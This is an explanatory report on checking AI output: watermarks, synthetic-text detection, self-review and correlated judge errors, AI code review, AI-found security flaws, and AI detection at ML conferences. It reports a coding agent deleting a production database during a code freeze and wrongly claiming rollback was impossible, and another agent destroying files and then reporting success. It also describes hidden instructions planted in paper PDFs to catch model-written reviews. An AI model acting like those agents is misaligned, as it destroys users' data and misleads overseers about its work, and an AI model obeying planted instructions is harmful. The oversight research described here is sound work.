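Provenance methods check where text came from, not how good it is. A filter that perfectly removed AI text would discard a computer-checked proof if an AI wrote it and keep a person's false medical advice. But it would also keep unusual human writing that most judges would score poorly, so it could protect the tail of the data distribution, which many verifiers don't.

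A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer builds into a model's output. In one common design, the program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token, then slightly raises the probability of one half, labeled "green". Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Unmarked text of T tokens should contain about T/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √T/2. A count of 130 in a 200-token passage is more than four standard deviations above the expected 100. Unmarked text would reach this count only once or twice in 100,000 passages.

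Statistical tests detect watermarks well, but they miss some AI-generated text. The signal is weak where the model has little choice of words, as in quotations or standard code, and paraphrasing or translation can remove it. People who run an open-weight model can usually turn the watermark off. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Watermarks are more useful to a developer who wants to keep its own models' output out of its next training set.

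Without a watermark, developers have to look for indirect signs that text is synthetic. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection of text at once, so that errors on single documents partly average out. It measures the variety of the collection's vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences and how much three small language models differ in their estimates of the text's predictability. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text known to predate widespread generative AI.

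The results are preliminary. On artificial collections built from repetitive templates, vocabulary alone tracked the share of AI text slightly better than the combined score. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, the method flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Setting the threshold with a separate calibration set brought the rate to 4–7% in every field, but most of these "human" samples also came from templates.

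Removing suspicious text can also destroy real content. In a test with eight invented facts, Myakala and colleagues deleted the parts of a training set that scored as most suspicious, then fine-tuned a small model on the rest. The model still recalled the facts after the researchers removed 60% of the set. At 75%, they were deleting the facts themselves, and recall fell. The test couldn't show any benefit from filtering because the unfiltered text hadn't impaired recall.

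Computing time is a further obstacle. The three-model comparison took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on a single processor core. At that rate, the 17 trillion tokens used for the largest Trinity model would take about 60 million to 120 million core-hours. Graphics processors and batching would reduce this, but Myakala and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

Archives avoid much of the detection problem. If a crawler saved a page before 2022, no later chatbot can have written that copy. Visokay and colleagues relied on this to measure false alarms with old web snapshots, and SynthSentry needs a similar reference sample. Old archives aren't purely human-written, since machine translation and automatically generated pages were already common. They also underrepresent languages with little presence on the web, and they contain nothing about later events, discoveries or software.

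In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, models also need fresh real data to keep improving, and an archive can't supply it. Developers therefore still need current material with a traceable origin, such as sensor measurements or text that a publisher can attribute to a known author.

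## Self-review and correlated errors: when the checker shares the maker's faults

Most of the verifiers discussed so far were separate from the model whose output they checked. A developer can also have a model score its own answers, then train it on the ones it accepts. The verifier then changes every time the model trains, and it probably misses the same kinds of mistakes that the model makes when answering. Using a different model as the verifier solves the first problem, but it solves the second only if the two models make different mistakes.

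### Code models that review their own programs

Song and colleagues compared self-review with outside checks on four small code models, ranging from 1.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.

In the runs without review, every program went into training. Two filters applied fixed outside checks. One kept programs that compiled, meaning that Python could translate them into runnable instructions, and the other kept programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. The remaining two filters relied on the model itself. One kept the quarter of its programs that the model found most predictable. The other kept the quarter with the highest value of

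log P(good) − log P(bad)

where P(good) and P(bad) are the probabilities that the model gave to each word as a verdict on the program.

The table shows how many of the 164 Python exercises in the HumanEval+ benchmark each model solved before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model | Start | No review | Compiles | Length and repetition | Self: predictable | Self: good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
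| SantaCoder | 28 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 45 | 17 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 61 | 7 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Code Llama-7B | 47 | 22 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

Every model ended far below its starting score under every regime. For three of the four models, the best final score came from a self-review filter. But on MBPP+, another set of basic Python problems, SantaCoder did best with the length and repetition rules, Qwen2.5-Coder did best with the compile check, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review.

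The compile check changed what went into training. In the fifth round, 89.8% of the Qwen2.5-Coder programs it accepted counted as valid when run, compared with 33.4% without review and 32.0% under self-review. By this measure, self-review hardly filtered anything. But the standard of validity seems lenient. In a breakdown of similar figures, Song and colleagues count a program as passing if it stopped only because a library was missing. About 11% to 12% of the compile-checked programs ran cleanly, compared with 4% to 6% of the unreviewed ones. Running cleanly also doesn't guarantee that a program does the right thing, which is what the benchmarks test.

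Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs checks grounded outside the model. Their scores don't support this, because the outside checks they tried also failed, and none of those checks tested whether a program did its task. The scores also don't show that self-review is better. It beat the best outside check by four or five problems on three models and lost by two on Code Llama, but a score near 20 out of 164 has a standard error of about four problems, so these differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favored self-review, which picked its 5,000 programs from 20,000 candidates, while the compile check picked from about 5,600.

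The results vary a lot from round to round. SantaCoder's scores with the good-or-bad filter were 18, 13, 12, 10 and 17. If the experiment had ended after round four, that filter would have had the lowest score of the five regimes instead of the highest. In another test, the researchers randomly reversed some of an outside filter's decisions and scored the model on HumanEval, an earlier version of the benchmark. The model kept 23% of its starting score with the intact filter, 4% when they reversed one decision in 20, and 26% when they reversed one in five. Damaging a filter more should not make it work better, so chance probably explains much of the difference between regimes.

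The paper's reporting is also inconsistent. It describes 200 attempts at each problem, yet every HumanEval+ score is a whole number of problems, as if the model had tried each one once. Its summary lists the predictability filter as Code Llama's best self-review result, at 22 problems, but the full results give 26 for the good-or-bad filter.

### When self-review is the same as no review

The paper's theorem is on firmer ground than its scores. It concerns the case, mentioned in the previous section, in which a reviewer accepts every program the model is likely to write for a task with the same probability, here called κ(x). The overall acceptance rate is then κ(x) too, so it cancels out of that section's formula for the accepted answers:

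q(c | x) = p(c | x) · κ(x) / κ(x) = p(c | x)

The reviewer rejects some programs, but the mix that remains is unchanged, so training on it is the same as training without review. This holds even if the acceptance rate differs between tasks, as long as each task keeps its share of the training data.

The algebra applies to any reviewer, including a tired person who approves everything. Self-review matters because there is a reason to expect it to produce equal scores. The model may rate its usual style highly, and as its output narrows, all of its programs come to share that style. But the theorem assumes equal scores and doesn't prove that self-review leads to them. The experiment didn't test for equal scores directly either. Both self-review filters ranked the programs and aimed to keep the top quarter, so even tiny differences in score affected the selection. Song and colleagues report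 that the good-or-bad scores rose while correctness fell, but if every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. A direct test would measure how well the scores separate working programs from failing ones on the same task, and whether that separation shrinks over the rounds.

A related result describes when AI review is safe. Suppose an AI reviewer's acceptance probabilities are always within ε of a good outside reviewer's, and the outside reviewer would accept at least a share z of what the model writes. Then the total variation distance between the distributions of programs the two reviewers accept is at most ε/z. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, the limit is 0.1. If the model deteriorates until the outside reviewer would accept only a tenth of its programs, the limit rises to 0.5, even though the AI reviewer is as accurate as before.

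Something close to the theorem's condition can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. One common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and rewards each answer according to how far it scores above the group's average. If the verifier gives every answer in the group the same grade, the model learns nothing from that group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found signs that one verifier's mistakes on answers from Qwen2.5 models cluster within groups, although some of the clustering may arise only because certain prompts are harder than others. It argues that adding more verifiers to a vote would not address this kind of error.

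Models are also worse at telling good work from bad when they review it in the same conversation in which they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate them from 0 to 10, then used tests to establish which patches worked. When a patch appeared in a new conversation, a working patch outscored a failing one in 99% of pairs. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated a patch it had written in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose in both cases, most of all for failing patches. Starting a new conversation is easy and removes this part of the problem, but the model still lacks any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the patch.

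### How much models favor their own text

A reviewer might also recognize its own writing and prefer it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 preferred its own news summaries in 59% of comparisons and the alternative in 18%, with the rest ambiguous. Training GPT-3.5 on 500 examples to recognize its own summaries raised its recognition rate from 27% to 85% and its preference for them from 30% to 85%. Training it to count vowels instead, as a control, also made its verdicts less ambiguous, but it preferred its own summaries in 57% of comparisons and the alternative in 37%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the larger shift.

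However, a model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of that preference was correct. The bias persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered wrongly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this overstates the bias. A judge that got a question wrong may simply be unable to tell which answer is better, and will then sometimes pick its own by chance. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured

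(chance of choosing its own wrong answer) − (chance of choosing the other model's wrong answer)

A model can choose its own wrong answers without favoring them because they are its own. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers over correct ones 33.5% of the time, but it was 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose another model's wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

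Some bias remained after the correction. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B still favored its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. In the Qwen2.5 family, the corrected bias was near or below zero for the three smallest models, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Larger models may be more biased, but a majority vote of three other models decided which AlpacaEval answers were better, so errors shared by those three could have distorted the figures. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that it does.

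Developers can't correct for self-preference by lowering every model's ratings of its own answers by the same amount, because self-preference varies too much between models. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) measured self-preference from −38% to +90%, with some models rating their own answers lower than other judges did.

For a correction loop, it may matter less whether a judge favors its own answers or is merely confused, because either way it accepts wrong answers to questions it can't answer itself. Hiding who wrote an answer won't help with the confusion. A different judge helps only if it can answer questions that the first one can't.

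### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much models differ by measuring how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

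These chance levels are probably too low, because they are calculated as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. If the answer key has a mistake, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. But neither problem easily explains why some pairs agreed much more than others. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size.

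They also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. A count shows how this can bias the scores. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a weaker model answers 60 correctly, and both are right on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 15, the judge marks 55 + 5 = 60 of the weaker model's answers correct, which matches its true score. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 correct, four more than the true score.

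If a model is better than the judge, the judge scores it too low instead of too high. If the model answers 90 questions correctly and the judge gets 76 of those right, the judge gives the model a score of about 80, because it marks correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues saw both effects in their data, and some judges inflated the scores of models from their own company especially strongly. A loop that relies on such a judge would tend to penalize the answers from which the judge's successor could learn most.

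Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four wrong options would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² / 4 = 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near tie between two options doesn't count as complete disagreement.)

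Nine judge models then graded, without an answer key, the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

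Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, and they gained more on tasks where they differed more from the smaller model. This makes sense because a model can learn little from labels that match the answers it would already give, including its mistakes.

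Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which is the most worrying finding for AI oversight. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. These are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the models in both studies are now old. If the pattern still holds, switching to a competitor's model for checking will add less independence as models improve and their work becomes harder for people to check.

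### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 5.5%. Out of 10,000 faults, 550 get through instead of 100, so treating two approvals as independent understates the risk. At this correlation, each checker would have to miss only about 2% of faults for the joint rate to fall to 1%. The second checker misses 55% of the faults that the first one missed, but catching the other 45% may well make it worth using.

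In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation in a panel of nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the two checkers in the example would both miss 4.5% of faults.

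A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

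Drawing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that panels of people have about four to six effective votes on these tasks. That comparison favors people, because the answer most people gave was counted as correct, so a majority of them could never be wrong together. Many of the items are also ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily mistaken. But the models had only about 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

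Giving less weight to judges that depend on one another has had mixed results. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found dependence among 18 models, both within and across their six families. Its weighted vote beat a simple majority in a panel of three judges. Kohli tried a similar correlation-based weighting on nine judges. It closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Voting can't recover a correct answer that none of the judges gives.

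### Making the checks less alike

Correlations measured on short questions may not carry over to long documents or programs, where reviewers can differ in what they notice. Tae-Eun Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with a set of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 64.

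This could be because the outside reviewer was better or because it was a different model, and both explanations fit equally well. On the items where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The outside reviewers also had gaps in their knowledge, which sometimes led them to report real features or tools as nonexistent.

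The data have serious weaknesses. The Claude reviews survive only as transcriptions, and an automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, partly by comparing the review's words with Korean descriptions of the errors. In the main comparison, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, so the matcher may have undercounted what they found. By its count, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. They had 65, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3.

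Some developers evaluate with a model family that they never use in the systems under test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends this but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. Giving the checker different information may therefore help more than switching to a different model family. Two models that believe the same false claim about a drug can still discover the mistake if one of them has to look up the prescribing information. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of judges is likely to miss the same false claims, and checks only those approvals against evidence. Taking information away seems less useful. When Tae-Eun Song withheld the original request from the reviewers, GPT-5.4's overall score barely changed.

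Tools add another kind of independence, because a compiler or a calculator doesn't fail for the same reasons as a language model. But what the tool checks often depends on the model. If a model leaves out public holidays when it writes a function to count working days, it may leave them out again when it writes the tests, and the faulty code will then pass. Tests written by someone else, or taken from records of real cases, avoid this.

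Calibration against people is the only one of these measures that shows how large the shared error is. Kim and colleagues advise doing it separately for each pair of judge and model, since a judge that is accurate about one model can be far off about another. Developers can save effort by having people review the cases on which the AI judges disagree, but they also need people to check a random sample of the cases on which all the judges agree. In Kohli's main dataset, reviewing only the disagreements would have covered 681 of 1,000 items and could have corrected 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 were among the 319 unanimous verdicts.

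To estimate a joint miss rate of 5.5% with a standard error of one percentage point, a developer needs only about 520 known faults. Planting faults is the easiest way to get that many, but planted faults may be easier to find than the ones a model makes by itself, in which case the estimate would be too low.

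## AI used to repair AI-made problems in software, security and publishing

Developers already use AI to review code and search software for security flaws, and conferences use it to comment on papers and detect AI-written text. An AI checker that misses many faults can still be worth using if the repairs it prompts remove more faults than they add. How well this works also depends on which faults the repairs remove and add, and on who checks the result.

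### How a backlog settles or grows

An invented example shows why the side effects of repair matter. Suppose 100 new faults appear in each period, half of the existing faults get fixed, and each fix adds i new faults on average. The backlog B then changes as follows:

B_{t+1} = B_t + 100 − 0.5 · B_t + i · 0.5 · B_t

It stops changing when the net number of faults removed per period, 0.5 · (1 − i) · B, equals the 100 that arrive:

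B = 100 / (0.5 · (1 − i))

| New faults per fix (i) | Backlog settles at | Fixes per period by then | Periods to get 90% of the way, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 125 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 500 | 22 |
| 1 | no limit | keeps rising | never |

At i = 1 the repairs achieve nothing, and the backlog grows by 100 every period. Above 1, the growth accelerates.

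At first, the backlog differs little between a good process and a bad one. Starting from zero, it reaches 160 after two periods at i = 0.2 and 190 at i = 0.8. The worse process eventually makes four times as many fixes, so anyone who counted only fixes would prefer it.

The example optimistically assumes that repair capacity grows with the backlog. Suppose instead that a team can make at most 125 fixes per period. At i = 0.2, this removes a net 100 faults, just enough to match the 100 that arrive. If the team produces 50% more code with the same number of faults per line, 150 faults arrive per period and the backlog grows by 50 each period.

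### AI review of code changes

GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, launched Copilot code review in April 2025. The tool reviews a developer's proposed change, known as a pull request, before anyone merges it into the main code. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that usage has grown tenfold since the launch and that the tool now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. It gives feedback in 71% of its reviews. More than 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every pull request.

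These figures measure activity. GitHub also tracks whether developers give comments a thumbs-up and whether they resolve flagged issues before merging, which is closer to measuring benefit. But a resolved issue may have been trivial, and its fix may have added a fault, so neither indicator gives a value for i. One customer, the payments company WEX, credits Copilot with helping it ship about 30% more code. In the backlog example, the extra code would bring in more faults unless the code also became cleaner. A fair test would assign AI review to some teams at random, then compare the teams' defects and rework after release.

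It is also unclear how often people consider the AI's comments. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) describes a new measure that separates developers who engage with the tool's reviews from those whose code is reviewed but who don't engage. GitHub gives the example of an administrator reporting that AI review covers every repository while 60% of users actively engage with it.

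*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests on which human engineers had left substantive comments. The models were shown the changed lines and a short summary, and found 21% to 31% of the issues the engineers had raised. (The abstract gives the range as 15% to 31%, but no model in the results scored below 21%.) A judge model classed 19% to 42% of the AI comments as fabricated, meaning that they made false claims or referred to code the reviewing model hadn't seen.

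All eight models' reviews scored lower when the models also received surrounding code and outlines of the tests. Kumar says the scores fell with each addition, but two models' scores rose slightly at the last step.

The detection rates probably understate what current tools can do. The prompt asked for only four to six issues and allowed about 2,000 tokens of context, whereas GitHub's tool can explore the whole repository. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old. Correct comments also didn't count towards detection if no person had made them. The study had no human baseline, but Kumar suggests, from earlier literature, that a second human reviewer might find 50% to 70% of the issues. An AI reviewer that finds 30% of what people find, along with some things they miss, may be a useful addition to human review but a poor replacement for it.

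### Agents that cannot undo their own damage

Repair can fail when the system that caused the damage also tries to undo it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

In the other incident, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. The agent listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success. Looking in the new folder would have revealed the mistake, because the old one would have been empty whether the files had moved or vanished. When the user asked the agent to reverse the operation, it couldn't find the files.

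Two anecdotes don't show how often this happens, and agents have improved a great deal since. But Vanlightly's remedy doesn't depend on the failure rate. Backups, old versions of data and logs of every operation should exist outside the agent's control, so that a person can restore the system even if the agent's account is wrong. This also limits the harm from bad repairs, because people can reverse them.

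### Finding security flaws faster than people can fix them

AI creates security problems both by writing faulty code and by making it easier to find and exploit mistakes that programmers made years ago. Because attackers as well as defenders can use AI this way, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, giving it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

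Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. While testing a newer Claude model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

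It is uncertain how much of this came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mainly in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

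The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for running Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI suggests that the model's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms, partly because a working exploit helps confirm that a flaw is real. Fewer false alarms would save time for the people who check the reports.

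Those people are the bottleneck. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by late May, 75 had patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of every severity.

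In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic said the count was low because most reports were still within the usual 90-day period before publication and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. It withheld details because attackers could use them against unpatched software. These explanations were reasonable in May but should have become less important as the months passed.

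The gap persisted about five months after Glasswing began, when Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. Of these, 202 were fixed and 2,096 had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix, up from at most 1,499 in May. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, but even with that figure about 1,880 reports would remain open.

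The ledger also listed 245 findings as withdrawn, more than it listed as fixed, so Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of findings are real. Withdrawn findings make up 9% of all entries but about 55% of those that Anthropic has marked as either fixed or withdrawn, so the final rate depends on how the open reports are resolved. Claude's severity ratings look less reliable. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

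Reports that overrate a flaw's severity take maintainers' time away from other work. Maintainers already face what Anthropic calls a "deluge" of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down. But delaying reports is also risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people can evidently find the same flaws, and some of them could be attackers.

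Patching is faster where an organization can fix its own code. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security product used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Reports about open-source code have to go through outside reviewers and volunteers, who can't work more hours to keep up with the number of findings. Neither set of figures includes faults that the patches introduced.

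### AI-written papers and the tools that detect them

In scientific publishing, AI has made papers and reviews much easier to produce, but checking them still takes an expert's time. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, required authors in its position-paper track, which publishes arguments more than experiments, to write most of the text themselves. The organizers reasoned that authors who submit AI text shift the work of verifying it to reviewers.

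They then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector discussed earlier. It splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and reports the share of windows it classifies as AI. In 2026, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%, up from 8.2% in 2025. But a window can count as AI even if a person wrote some of it. With windows of about 100 words, only 2.2% of the same submissions scored 100%, and the share scoring at least 90% was 12.7% instead of 42.7%.

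The smaller windows also made the detector less sensitive. The organizers had ChatGPT write ten papers, and with 100-word windows none scored 100% and three scored below 90%. So neither 28.2% nor 2.2% is a direct estimate of how many submissions AI wrote. Using the smaller windows, the organizers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and requested evidence such as a version history for another 123. They rejected 22 of the 178 at scores as low as 50% because their authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing.

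As a control, the organizers scored 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and none reached 50%. With a sample that small, the false-alarm rate could still be almost 2%, or about 18 of the year's 969 submissions. NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Papers that people drafted themselves and then had AI revise heavily are harder to classify. The organizers tested several kinds of permitted editing and saw no false alarms, but they used only ten short passages.

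### AI-written reviews

The reviewers who are supposed to catch bad AI-written papers also use AI. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analyzed reviews and papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another major machine-learning conference. Pangram's detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. It also classed 9% of submitted papers as more than half AI text. When tested on ICLR's 2022 reviews, the detector mistook no human review for a fully AI-generated one and wrongly found light AI editing in about one in 1,000. ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the output.

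Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but the main weakness is in the control. Reviews from 2022 can show how often the detector misjudges purely human text, but not how it classifies human reviews polished with AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classed such polished reviews as AI-written.

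ICML 2026, where Kim and colleagues worked with the organizers, shows how much the measured share depends on the method. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. To catch violations, the organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling a model to include two phrases, picked at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. A person checked every case, and the organizers calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review was one in 10,000. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule.

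The method mostly catches reviewers who upload a PDF to a model and paste the answer into their review. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In an anonymous survey, which excluded the reviewers already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. Pangram classed only 52.2% of reviews of the papers under the ban as human-written. The rest probably include some by people who only used a model to polish their wording, which also broke the rule. The hidden phrases made false accusations very unlikely but missed most violations. The detector may have caught far more, but nobody has measured its error rate on this kind of text.

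The organizers also ran a randomized comparison. Among papers whose authors had agreed to either policy, they randomly moved 10% to the ban and left the rest under a policy that let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish reviews. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

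This seems to conflict with Emi's finding that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. But less engaged reviewers may be both more generous and more likely to use AI, which would produce Emi's correlation even if AI changed no one's score. The trial avoids that problem, but it compared policies that many reviewers ignored. Pangram flagged AI involvement in 41% of reviews under the ban and 63% otherwise. If the effect of AI is proportional to its use, that 22-point difference would reveal only about a fifth of the full effect. The trial also did not measure whether the reviews were correct.

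### Evidence that AI review improves papers

An openly labeled AI review avoids the deception and leaves people free to discount it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated such reviews for 22,977 papers at the AAAI-26 conference in under a day, for less than $1 each. The system examined each paper in several stages, using tools to run code and search the web, then criticized and revised its own review. It did not score papers or replace any human reviewers.

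In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors themselves and focused more on minor points. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Some respondents feared that reviewers would lose their skills in the long run.

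Biswas and colleagues also used a model to plant 783 faults in published papers. The system's reviews identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Its detection rate was highest for faults in correctness, at 76%, and lowest for faults in a paper's significance, at 45%. Another model judged whether each review had found the fault, so both the planted faults and the scoring may favor what models detect easily.

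AI reviews may have improved since. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also mention two smaller comparisons with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*. Two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on most criteria.

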